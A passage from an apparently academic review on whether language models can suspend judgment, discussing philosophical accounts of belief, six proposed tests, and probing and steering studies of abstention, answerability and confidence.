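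A text generator also has more options than a classifier. If a user asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, it can reply that there is no such novel, whereas the dog classifier can't say that the picture shows a cat. It can also ask which *Casino Royale* the user means. P versus NP fits neither of Schuster's reasons for abstaining. It isn't an outlier, because it appears often in training text, and it isn't ambiguous, because expert opinion strongly favours one answer.

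### Whether language models have beliefs

If language models can't have beliefs, a model that says "I don't know" may not be suspending judgment any more than a coffee cup is. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) find it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowing something involves believing it. They note that people can learn from things that know nothing, such as tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife.

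Hofweber and colleagues base their own argument on the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. In pretraining, a model's internal states only have to help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pretraining don't generally have beliefs. If later training rewards truthful answers, the internal states can acquire the function of being true, and they might then be beliefs. Norms of coherence would apply to such a model, so it ought not to believe both a proposition and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that human raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true.

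Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a proposition p. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and let a be its total probability for replies that assent, such as "yes", and d its total for replies that dissent. Then

credence in p = a / (a + d)

The formula ignores every reply except "yes" and "no". Suppose we ask two models whether P equals NP. One answers "yes" 25% of the time and "no" 75% of the time. The other answers "yes" 1% of the time, "no" 3%, and some form of "nobody knows" the remaining 96%. Under the formula, both have a credence of 0.25. Ignoring other replies makes sense for measuring how strongly a model believes something, but it excludes the behaviour that would suggest suspended judgment.

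Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences but find the current evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual experimental techniques may not measure them correctly.

Other philosophers ask what an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

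- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to be right;
- coherence: it is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences;
- uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects;
- use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Accuracy alone is a weak standard. In earlier work, the same two authors examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

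Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for when a model represents a property of its input. The model's hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the states must be able to misrepresent the property. In her example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense as an explanation only if the state can be wrong.

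In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) adds that the system must be able to use the information in a way that fits its content. Someone who uses a map of Toronto to find a street does this, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not.

Daniel Friedman (not Jane Friedman) and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that such internal findings are enough. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. Both states can influence a model's outputs, be fairly coherent, and appear across subjects, so a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards might be either. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the practical stakes alone, while acceptance can change with the stakes.

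The same problem arises for neutrality. A model instructed to take no side on political questions may give neutral replies while having a definite opinion, or at least a high credence, in its hidden states. On Flamini's account this could be suspended acceptance, but it wouldn't be neutral opinion. Friedman and Duede are right that one would have to vary the instructions and the stakes to find out which it is. They also suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions about models without looking inside. That is less helpful here, because Chow's rule shows how two different mechanisms can produce identical replies, so the evidence has to include both internal states and behaviour.

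### Six tests

None of these works sets out tests for suspended judgment in a text generator. Combined with the philosophical accounts, their standards suggest six.

1. Readability: a probe can detect the state, even on subjects and wordings that were not in the probe's training data.
2. Matched confidence: the state differs between some questions on which the model is equally confident.
3. Question: the state concerns a particular question, not the conversation as a whole.
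4. Reasons: the state occurs when there are different reasons to be neutral, and it is not just a sign of unfamiliar material.
5. Use: the model uses the state to produce its output, in a way that fits what the state is about.
6. Inquiry: the state makes the model more likely to look for the answer, and it ends when the model has the answer.

Negation is a good check on whether suspended judgment can be read from a model's internal states. When a sentence changes from "P equals NP" to "P does not equal NP", a state that represents belief should reverse, but one that represents suspended judgment should stay the same, because a person who is neutral on a proposition is also neutral on its negation.

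For the matched-confidence test, experimenters need to match all the answer probabilities, not just the highest. Suppose a model puts 50% on each of two answers to one question, and on another question puts 50% on one answer and 1% on each of fifty others. The highest probability is the same, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 3.8 bits in the second. Experimenters should also exclude "I don't know" when they calculate these probabilities. If suspended judgment makes that reply more likely, matching its probability would hide the effect.

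The question test can use two questions in one prompt, such as whether P equals NP and when *Pride and Prejudice* came out. Removing the state associated with P versus NP should change the model's answer to that question but not the date it gives for the novel. If all the model's answers become more confident, the state was probably a general tendency towards caution.

Experimenters can separate suspended judgment from unfamiliarity by varying the two independently. The state should be present when a model is asked whether P equals NP, a familiar but unanswered question, and absent when it is asked who wrote an unfamiliar novel whose author is named in the prompt. The invented novel *Starlight Reverie* is a poor example of suspended judgment, because once a model registers that the novel doesn't exist, there is no author to be undecided about. Jane Friedman makes the same point about the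 colour of the Ferrari belonging to Jefferson, who never had one. A direction that separates invented novels from real ones may therefore have little to do with suspended judgment, however often it produces "I don't know".

To pass the use test, the state must do more than make the model write "I don't know". Suppose experimenters add the state to a model that is planning a journey, to make it neutral on whether a bridge is open. The model should then stop relying on the bridge in its plan, perhaps by choosing another route or checking first. If it writes "I don't know whether the bridge is open" but still sends the traveller across, the state has changed the output without functioning as suspended judgment. Following Harding, the state should also sometimes be wrong. It might occur on a question the model could answer, and removing it should then restore the correct answer.

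Inquiry is easiest to test in a model that can search the web or ask the user. Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. A model that searches whenever its confidence is low would pass an easy test of inquiry. A harder test would include questions where searching is pointless, such as how tomorrow's coin toss will land. To check that suspended judgment ends for the right reason, experimenters can give the model either the answer or an irrelevant passage of the same length.

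### Which accounts need which tests

If suspended judgment is just a middling credence, a state needs to pass only the readability and use tests. It should fail the matched-confidence test, because two questions with the same credences would involve the same state. The other accounts need a difference that confidence doesn't explain, as in the cases of McGrath's patient and Flamini's detective.

The question test matters most to Jane Friedman's account, which also requires the whole inquiry test. Masny's account requires the inquiry test too, but the model would also have to represent its own lack of belief, which none of the six tests covers directly. McGrath's account requires a weaker version of the inquiry test. The model should hold back its judgment and give one later or when some condition is met, but it need not search in the meantime.

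Wagner's account allows different results for different kinds of suspended judgment. A juror who is waiting for more witnesses should pass the inquiry test. Agnes, the physicist who has given up on her question, should fail the part of that test about looking for an answer but still pass the reasons test, since she is neutral on a question she knows very well. If researchers found separate states for these cases, that would fit Wagner's account better than one that treats suspended judgment as a single attitude.

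Guilielmo's account requires evidence about how the state arises, because the model must have finished examining the question and the examination must have caused its neutrality. A state that appears as soon as the model processes an unfamiliar name would not qualify. The older definition requires only that the model has considered the question.

### A richer probabilistic state

The two hypotheses about "I don't know" were that the model represents a question as open, or that it has only candidate answers with probabilities. A third is that the model also represents how its credences would change with new evidence. Two coins show the difference. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 1/2 in heads, and would keep it after seeing the coin land heads ten times in a row. Someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely also starts at 1/2. After h heads in n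 tosses, her credence that the next toss will land heads should be

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten heads in ten tosses, this is 11/12, or about 0.92. The two people start with the same credence but would respond differently to evidence.

The two people differ in how far their credences may move, but the second person doesn't expect hers to rise. After one toss it will be either 2/3 or 1/3, and since she considers both outcomes equally likely, the average is still 1/2. How far a credence may move is closely related to epistemic uncertainty.

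It is debatable whether a language model has credences that respond to evidence in this sense. Hofweber and colleagues argue that Bayesian norms, which govern how credences ought to change with evidence, don't yet apply to models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that information in a prompt may temporarily update a model's beliefs. The third hypothesis requires only this weaker claim. It can also hold if models update imperfectly, as *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports they did when irrelevant evidence made them less confident.

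A state of this kind could pass most of the six tests. It could be readable, belong to a particular question and affect the output. It could pass the matched-confidence test, because two questions with the same answer probabilities can differ in how evidence would change those probabilities. It would promote inquiry, since searching is worthwhile when the result could change the answer, and it would stop doing so once the model had the answer. It is less likely to pass the reasons test, because the fair coin and the local historian's birth year would produce very different states, one fixed until the toss and the other easy to change. Nothing in the hypothesis suggests that they would share a neutral state.

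To separate the first hypothesis from the third, experimenters would therefore have to match questions on both the current probabilities and how much further evidence would change them. If the model used a state that still differed between the matched questions, a richer set of credences would not be enough to explain it. Such matching will be difficult. Also, someone who thinks that suspended judgment is an imprecise or easily changed credence could accept the third hypothesis as a description of suspended judgment.

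### What the hypotheses predict

The three hypotheses make the following predictions about a model that has not simply memorised what to say about each question.

| Question | The model represents the question as open | The model has only answers with probabilities | The model also represents how evidence would change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local historian's birth year | The state is present; the model looks for a record and the state ends when it finds one | Every year has a low probability, so the model says "I don't know" | Every year has a low probability, but one record would change that, so the model searches |
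| Author of *Starlight Reverie* | The state is absent once the model registers that there is no such novel | Every author has a low probability, so the reply is the same as for the birth year | Every author has a low probability, and a search is unlikely to raise any of them |
| Release date of *Casino Royale* | The open question is which film the user means, so the model asks | The model gives the likelier date, or neither if they are close | More facts about the films would not help, but the user's reply would, so the model asks |
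| Does P equal NP? | The state is present even if "no" has a high probability | The model answers "no" | The model answers "probably not", and only something like a proof would change its credence much |
| Tomorrow's coin toss | The state is present, but the model does not search before the toss | The odds are even, so the reply is the same as for any other 50–50 question | The odds are even and nothing available before the toss would change them, so the model does not search |

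P versus NP is the best question for telling the first two hypotheses apart, but it is also the one where memorised text causes the most problems. A question whose status has changed since the model's training ended would help.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis became such a question in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news,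 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Suppose someone proved the Riemann hypothesis. Experimenters could take a model whose training ended before the proof and ask it about the hypothesis with and without a report of the proof in its prompt. The model's parameters would be the same in both cases, and its most likely answer might be too, because it could already have put a high probability on "true" without a proof. If the model represents the question as open, it should stop doing so when the prompt includes the report, but it should still represent P versus NP, included in the same prompt, as open.

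A second report could be that computers had checked many more cases of the Riemann hypothesis without finding an exception. This should raise the model's confidence but leave the question open. If the two reports raised confidence equally and only the proof ended the state, confidence alone could not explain why it ended. The third hypothesis could still explain it, because later evidence is less likely to change a credence based on a checked proof.

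The experiment also needs controls. The model might dismiss the report because all its training text on the problem describes it as unsolved, so experimenters should check whether the model accepts the report. It might also repeat whatever its prompt contains. Friedman and Duede describe work by Geng and colleagues in which models changed their stated beliefs after reading or debating, even when the material was not meant to persuade them. Experimenters could help detect this by giving the model an obviously unreliable claim to have settled P versus NP. A model that evaluates such claims should still treat the problem as open.

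## What can be read from a model's internal states

If a model can be neutral about a statement, its hidden states for that statement should differ from those for statements it treats as true or false. Most probes for truth can't show this difference because they have only two labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third label, "neither". They tested their probe on 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

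Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as true for a model if the model's stored knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if both have too little. They don't assume that support for a statement and support for its negation add up to 1, so a model could have support of only 0.05 for a claim about a place it has no information on, and the same for the claim's negation. If the two always added up to 1 and "enough" meant 0.9, "neither" would cover support between 0.1 and 0.9, just like the simple proposal that suspended judgment is a middling credence.

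### A probe with three labels

The researchers built three datasets of short statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean, with 22,655 statements in total. The true and false statements come from reference databases. The "neither" statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". About half the statements contain "not".

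An ordinary truth probe learns from true and false statements and places every statement on a single scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combined such probes with conformal prediction so that the probes could also output "neither". This method uses extra labelled examples to give each new statement a set of plausible labels. For statements like those in the examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The researchers counted the result as "neither" if the set was empty or contained both "true" and "false".

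Even so, these probes often confidently labelled statements about made-up things as true or false. On Llama-3-8B, one probe separated true claims about cities from false ones well, but gave most claims about made-up cities scores typical of either true or false claims. Training on true and false statements sets the scores for those two groups, but doesn't make the probe give other statements scores in between.

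Most truth probes also read only the last token, which may be the wrong place to look. In one example, a probe correctly labelled a claim false at the full stop, but its label changed to true at a question mark later in the prompt. The three-way probe uses every token instead. To find the signal for "true", the researchers

1. treat each statement as a bag of hidden states, one per token, and train a linear classifier on the assumption that the bag of a true statement has at least one token with the signal, while other bags have none;
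2. score the tokens of the true statements with this classifier and keep the high-scoring ones from the end of each statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", since nothing before that point is true or false;
3. train an ordinary linear classifier to separate those tokens from all the others.

They do the same for "false" and "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities. The table gives the results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. Each figure is an average over the 16 models, using each model's best layer.

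| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe works on subjects it was not trained on, though less well when trained only on cities. These scores combine all three labels, so they don't show how well it identifies "neither" on new subjects. A simpler three-way classifier that read only the last token also did much better than ordinary truth probes, so most of the improvement over them came from adding the third label.

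Asking the models directly worked less well. When the researchers put each statement into a multiple-choice prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often, and small changes to the instructions sometimes changed the scores a lot.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. The pair spans an average of 1.93 independent directions, on a measure that would be close to 1 for opposites and has a maximum of 2.

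As a toy example, suppose the average true statement has the hidden state (1, 0), the average false one (−1, 0) and the average "neither" statement (0, 3). The direction that separates true statements from the rest runs from the average of the other two groups, (−0.5, 1.5), to (1, 0), so it is (1.5, −1.5). The same calculation for false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are at right angles, even though the true and false averages are exact opposites. If the "neither" average were (0, 0), the directions would be (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which are also exact opposites.

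The measured directions therefore suggest that the "neither" statements have some distinguishing property besides being midway between true and false, but that property need not be neutrality.

### Neutral or merely unfamiliar

The obvious alternative explanation is that the probe detects names the model has never processed before. That would be enough to label every "neither" statement correctly, because both names in these statements are made up, while the true and false statements contain only real ones. The contrast is sharper because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left out cities with fewer than 30,000 people, as well as drugs and diseases whose names never appear in several large collections of text.

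The negated statements don't show whether the probe detects anything more than unfamiliar names. The probe is supposed to label both the claim that Staakess is in Marbate and its negation "neither", but a detector of unfamiliar names would also do this, because both statements contain the same strange names.

Experimenters could apply the reasons test here by first stating in the prompt that Staakess is a city in Marbate. The probe should then stop labelling the claim "neither", even though the names would be just as unfamiliar. The researchers describe made-up names as stand-ins for facts a model could not have learned, and suggest that future work use events from after a model's training.

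They steered only along the "true" direction, so their steering experiments don't show whether models use the "neither" direction. They altered the hidden state just before the end of a statement, for example at "in" in "The city of Riga is in", and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed compared with random tokens. At the larger of two strengths, its probability changed by a significantly different amount in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison was with random tokens, not with wrong countries, so a direction that affected all plausible endings could also produce this result. The study is therefore some evidence that models use the "true" direction.

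A follow-up by a group that includes both researchers, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), compared made-up names with names from fiction. The group collected statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Neither Bikini Bottom nor Staakess is a real city, but Bikini Bottom appears often in ordinary text. They checked this difference in familiarity by measuring the probability that models gave to the words in each kind of statement. They also gave some of the invented names letter patterns similar to those of the fictional ones.

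The researchers then put 100 statements of one kind before a question about a real fact and counted how often a model stopped judging the fact true. Across 21 models, statements with made-up city names led the typical model to withdraw about 51% to 53% of its earlier "true" judgments about cities. Statements with city names from fiction led it to withdraw 27%, or 17% when the researchers used only statements that are true within the fiction. Results for word definitions followed the same pattern.

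The effect was far smaller when Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the made-up or fictional statements labelled "true". Fewer than 8% of the probe's "true" labels changed on any dataset, and fewer than 2% changed on cities. So a context full of strange names changes models' outputs much more than the altered labels change what a probe detects.

These results show that familiarity matters even among statements that all count as "neither". They don't show whether the original signal is a sign of unfamiliarity, since the study measures how stable "true" judgments are. One could test this by training the "neither" part of the probe on made-up names and seeing how it labels Bikini Bottom. Fiction would still be an imperfect test of suspended judgment, because someone who knows the cartoon knows that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific in the story and nowhere in reality.

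### Passages that lack the answer

Researchers can avoid strange names by giving a model a passage and asking about something the passage leaves out. In one item, they tell the model that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic and ask what came after Early Gothic. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used four datasets of this kind with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. One dataset, RepLiQA, has specially written documents on subjects that aren't on the web. Its answerable and unanswerable questions are both about unfamiliar things, so unfamiliarity alone can't distinguish them.

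Like Itai and colleagues, Lavi and colleagues find directions by subtracting group averages, here those of answerable questions from those of unanswerable ones. They do this at every layer and at several token positions. They prompt the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer. They add each candidate direction to the model's hidden states and keep the one that most increases the probability of "un", the first token of that reply.

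Used as a simple probe with a cutoff, the chosen direction was slightly less accurate within a dataset than a trained classifier, with average scores of 82 to 84 out of 100 compared with 87 to 88. But it transferred better to datasets not used in training, where its rate of detecting unanswerable questions dropped by 7% on average, compared with 30% for the classifier. The best cutoff varied between datasets, and adjusting it on labelled examples from the new dataset removed most of the remaining drop.

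Lavi and colleagues also applied these directions to questions without a passage. With adjusted cutoffs, the directions scored 71 to 79 on SelfAware, which includes subjective and philosophical questions as well as ones without a scientific consensus. They scored only 59 to 62 on CREPE, whose questions contain false assumptions. A state of suspended judgment should be absent for such questions, as it should be for the colour of Jefferson's Ferrari. The low score would therefore fit directions that track suspended judgment, but a weak signal of any other kind could also produce it.

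When the researchers steered the models by adding the direction at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, abstention fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. The near-total abstention on answerable questions is consistent with the direction representing the answer as missing. If it does, adding it should make the model represent the answer as missing, and so abstain, even when the answer is in the passage. Harding requires that a representation can be wrong in this way.

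But the direction may only have made the word "unanswerable" more likely, and the selection procedure favours directions with this effect. To pass the use test, steering would also have to change what the model does with the passage, for example by making it leave a gap after Early Gothic in a timeline of architectural styles. Each prompt had only one question, so it is unclear whether the direction concerns that question or makes the model cautious in general.

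### Questions that nobody can answer

A missing passage is different from a gap in human knowledge. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for this difference in six models. They used two datasets for each of three reasons why a question may have no answer:

- the question omits something, as in a maths problem without a necessary quantity;
- the passage omits the answer;
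- nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?"

The last group consists of SelfAware and part of another collection, KUQ, with questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactual events. This group is closest to P versus NP.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes did very well on the dataset they were trained on. They also transferred between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.995 on SelfAware itself but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

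The probes may have detected a style of question rather than separate representations of "nobody knows" and "the question leaves something out". Both collections of unknowable questions take their answerable questions from trivia datasets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.94 on each collection, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other.

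Kamiński and colleagues therefore removed the part of each hidden state that they could predict from the words. The probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the hidden states contain information beyond word counts. But the separation from the maths questions became less clear, with SelfAware probes in three of the six models now scoring 0.77 to 0.80 on the maths set, where they had scored close to chance before. The angles between directions at first suggested a separate representation in all six models, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how the numbers in a hidden state normally vary together.

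The researchers leave the question unresolved, which fits their evidence. If one direction marked all three kinds of question, it would be a better candidate for a general neutral state, because it would occur for different reasons. If "nobody knows" had its own direction, that might fit Wagner's view that there are several kinds of suspended judgment, but the direction might also only reflect which topics people describe as unsolved. The study includes no steering, so it doesn't show whether models use any of these signals.

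The same study examined whether the signal ends when the user supplies the missing information. In 423 conversations, a user described a task bit by bit, and the researchers marked the point at which the model had enough to complete it. For three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored only between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and later layers. A score below 0.5 means that a probe tended to rate conversations with missing information as more complete than those with enough.

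Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93. But knowing only how far a conversation had progressed gave the same score, because information is more likely to be missing early on. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes did about as well as a classifier that counted the user's words. Hidden states contain information about what is missing from a conversation, but these results don't show a state that begins when a question is opened and ends when it is answered.

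### Recall, truth and what the model can say

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that hidden states reveal whether an answer is true. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama and Chicago often appear together. For the little-known Brenda Johnston, a model might produce "Portland" without any information about her.

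They collected 12,293 such prompts and sorted the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B into these two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as based on an association.

Existing methods for detecting errors worked well on Llama's errors that were not based on an association, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on the same scale as before. They scored 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that were based on one, in some cases no better than guessing. The hidden states for these errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. When the researchers trained models to refuse, the models refused 82% of the prompts that had produced errors without an association, but only 33% of the prompts that had produced errors based on one.

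Part of this pattern comes from the sorting method, which separates the two kinds of error by how much the model relies on the subject's name. But correct answers and association-based errors also behaved alike when Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states of the subject or of the last token, which the sorting had not done.

This is a problem for detecting truth, but less of one for finding beliefs. A person who firmly believes that Obama was born in Chicago is in the same kind of state as one who believes that he was born in Honolulu, so one would expect true and false beliefs to look alike internally.

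The larger difficulty for suspended judgment is that a probe separating Brenda Johnston from Barack Obama may detect only that the model recalls nothing about one of them. That is closer to non-belief than to suspended judgment. In the group of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were errors without an association. P versus NP is an open question, but a model recalls a great deal about it, so a signal for failed recall should be absent.

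Reading hidden states may also add little beyond what can be achieved by instructing a model to abstain. Kamiński and colleagues built a program that withheld the answer to a single question whenever a probe classified it as unanswerable. The program raised correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unmodified model, but a one-line instruction to abstain when a question had no answer outperformed the program by 5 to 9 points. Poor cutoffs were much of the problem. In the two models for which the researchers examined this, the program withheld answers to nearly all the maths questions and to none in one of the passage datasets, although the probe usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance.

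Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the reverse for their three-way probe, which did better than asking the model. The two comparisons used different questions and prompts, so neither shows that hidden states are generally more or less informative than replies. In practice, a probe should at least be compared with asking the model under a good instruction.

### Missing answers and conflicting answers

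None of these probes separates having no evidence from having evidence on both sides. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes reading the two as separate quantities. In the paper's football examples, few texts name the coach of Forest Green Rovers, so a model may lack the answer. Many texts name a coach of Chelsea, but they name different people because the club has changed coaches several times.

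The proposal measures missing knowledge by how often a fact appears in the model's training text, and conflict by the entropy of the different versions of that fact. Suppose the text mentions the Forest Green coach twice, both times as Robbie Savage. The count is 2 and the entropy is 0. If the text mentions four different Chelsea coaches 500 times each, the count is 2,000 and the entropy is 2 bits. The model should search for the Forest Green coach and reason further about the Chelsea coach, for example by working out which of the four is the most recent.

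One could train two probes to estimate these quantities from hidden states, but Dey and colleagues report no results for such probes. In a preliminary experiment, they used two other measures of uncertainty to decide when Llama-2 should search. Searching selectively improved performance by 4.7% to 5.9% over never searching and by 2.1% to 3.3% over always searching. These results support having a model search only when it is uncertain, but they don't show that hidden states distinguish missing answers from conflicting ones.

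If the probes did work, their success would fit the hypothesis that a model represents how evidence would change its credences. Suppose the text has one statement for each side of one yes-or-no question, and 10,000 for each side of another. The entropy is 1 bit for both. If each statement counted like a toss of the coin with the unknown bias, one more "yes" would raise the credence in "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6 for the first question, but would hardly change it for the second. A count and an entropy together can therefore describe more than a single confidence figure can, even if no state represents a question as open.

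The scheme would also treat P versus NP as settled. Suppose the training text has 10,000 statements that P does not equal NP and 500 that it does. The count is high and the entropy is only about 0.28 bits, so with ordinary cutoffs the system would answer directly. Frequency in text is a poor measure of evidence here, because thousands of people can repeat the same unproved opinion. The Chelsea example has a similar weakness, since each of the four names was correct at some time and none is evidence against the others.

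How much a probe could add to the information given by a model's confidence depends partly on where in the model one looks. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four places to look for uncertainty: the updates that individual parts of the model make, the hidden states, the probabilities of tokens, and the meanings of complete answers. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a maths question, so its answers show no uncertainty, but its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. In another, the model's token probabilities are spread over many wordings of the same opinion.

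Liang and colleagues rank these places by how much information they contain. Token probabilities are computed from the final hidden state, so that state contains at least as much information as they do. But a probe of that state may only recover the probabilities. If open questions tend to have less certain answers than trivia questions, a probe for low confidence will separate the two groups quite well.

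### Which tests the probes pass

The table compares the signals with the six tests for suspended judgment.

| Test | "Neither" signal | Answerability direction | "Nobody knows" signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Probably: the three-way probe transfers across subjects, though its scores combine all labels | Yes for questions about passages, less well for other questions | Partly: it transfers between two collections that share a style |
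| Matched confidence | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Question | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reasons | Not shown: every example has made-up names | Partly: it also detects some questions without a consensus answer | Unresolved |
| Use | Untested | Partly: steering changes whether the model abstains | Untested |
| Inquiry | Untested | Untested | Not shown: probes trained on single questions fail to track when missing information arrives |

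Kamiński and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model's internal states distinguish a question that is open from one the model has low confidence in answering. They include unsolved problems in their probing experiments and control for wording, but not for the model's confidence in its answers. They note that the field needs a set of unknowable questions matched in wording to answerable ones.

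Two questions from complexity theory might match in both wording and the model's confidence. "Does P equal NP?" is open, while computer scientists have proved that the answer to "Does P equal EXPTIME?" is no. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The questions differ by only one word, and a model that follows the experts should put a high probability on "no" for both.

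Experimenters would need many such pairs with matched answer probabilities. They could train a probe on pairs from mathematics and test it on pairs from history or biology. If the probe still separated open questions from settled ones, low confidence could not explain the result. To rule out the possibility that the model had memorised a list of unsolved problems, they would still need to state in the prompt that a proof had been found, as in the experiment on the Riemann hypothesis.

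## What happens when a model's confidence is changed

The hypothesis that a model has only candidate answers with probabilities, and gives none when its confidence in the best one is too low, is the threshold account of abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested it in four phases:

1. The model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and the researchers record its confidence.
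2. The model answers the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.
3. The researchers steer the model's hidden states to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The prompt tells the model how confident it must be to answer.

### Predicting abstention from confidence

The questions are about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options for that one are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The model replies with a single digit, and its confidence is the probability of that digit. Kumaran and colleagues calibrated these probabilities on 1,000 other questions, so that answers with, say, 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. They used confidence from phase 1 to predict abstention in phase 2, because once a prompt offers the fifth option, the probabilities may already reflect a decision to abstain.

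OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its accuracy rose by only 5.4 percentage points even though it abstained on more than half the questions, so many of those were questions it would have got right.

The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which converts confidence into a chance of abstaining. With c for confidence in per cent, their figures for GPT-4o give approximately

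chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20))

At 77% confidence the exponent is 0, so GPT-4o's chance of abstaining is 1/2. At 90% the exponent is 13/20 = 0.65, and since e^0.65 is about 1.92, the chance is 1/2.92, or about 34%. At 60% it is about 70%. Dividing by 20 makes the change gradual. If the divisor were 1, GPT-4o would almost never abstain at 90% and almost always abstain at 60%.

The cutoff is less certain than the direction of the effect. The 77% figure matches a regression that includes other predictors, while the published coefficients for confidence alone put the cutoff at about 56%.

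Those other predictors were the difficulty of the question, how closely text from Wikipedia matched it, and its topic and wording. In the full regression, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, though their even points ranged from 38% to 74%. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

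### Steering towards and away from an answer

To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma, whose hidden states can be inspected. They took questions it had answered correctly in phase 2 and ranked them by margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 low-margin questions from the average for 25 high-margin ones. While Gemma answered 500 other questions, they added this direction to its hidden states or subtracted it from them.

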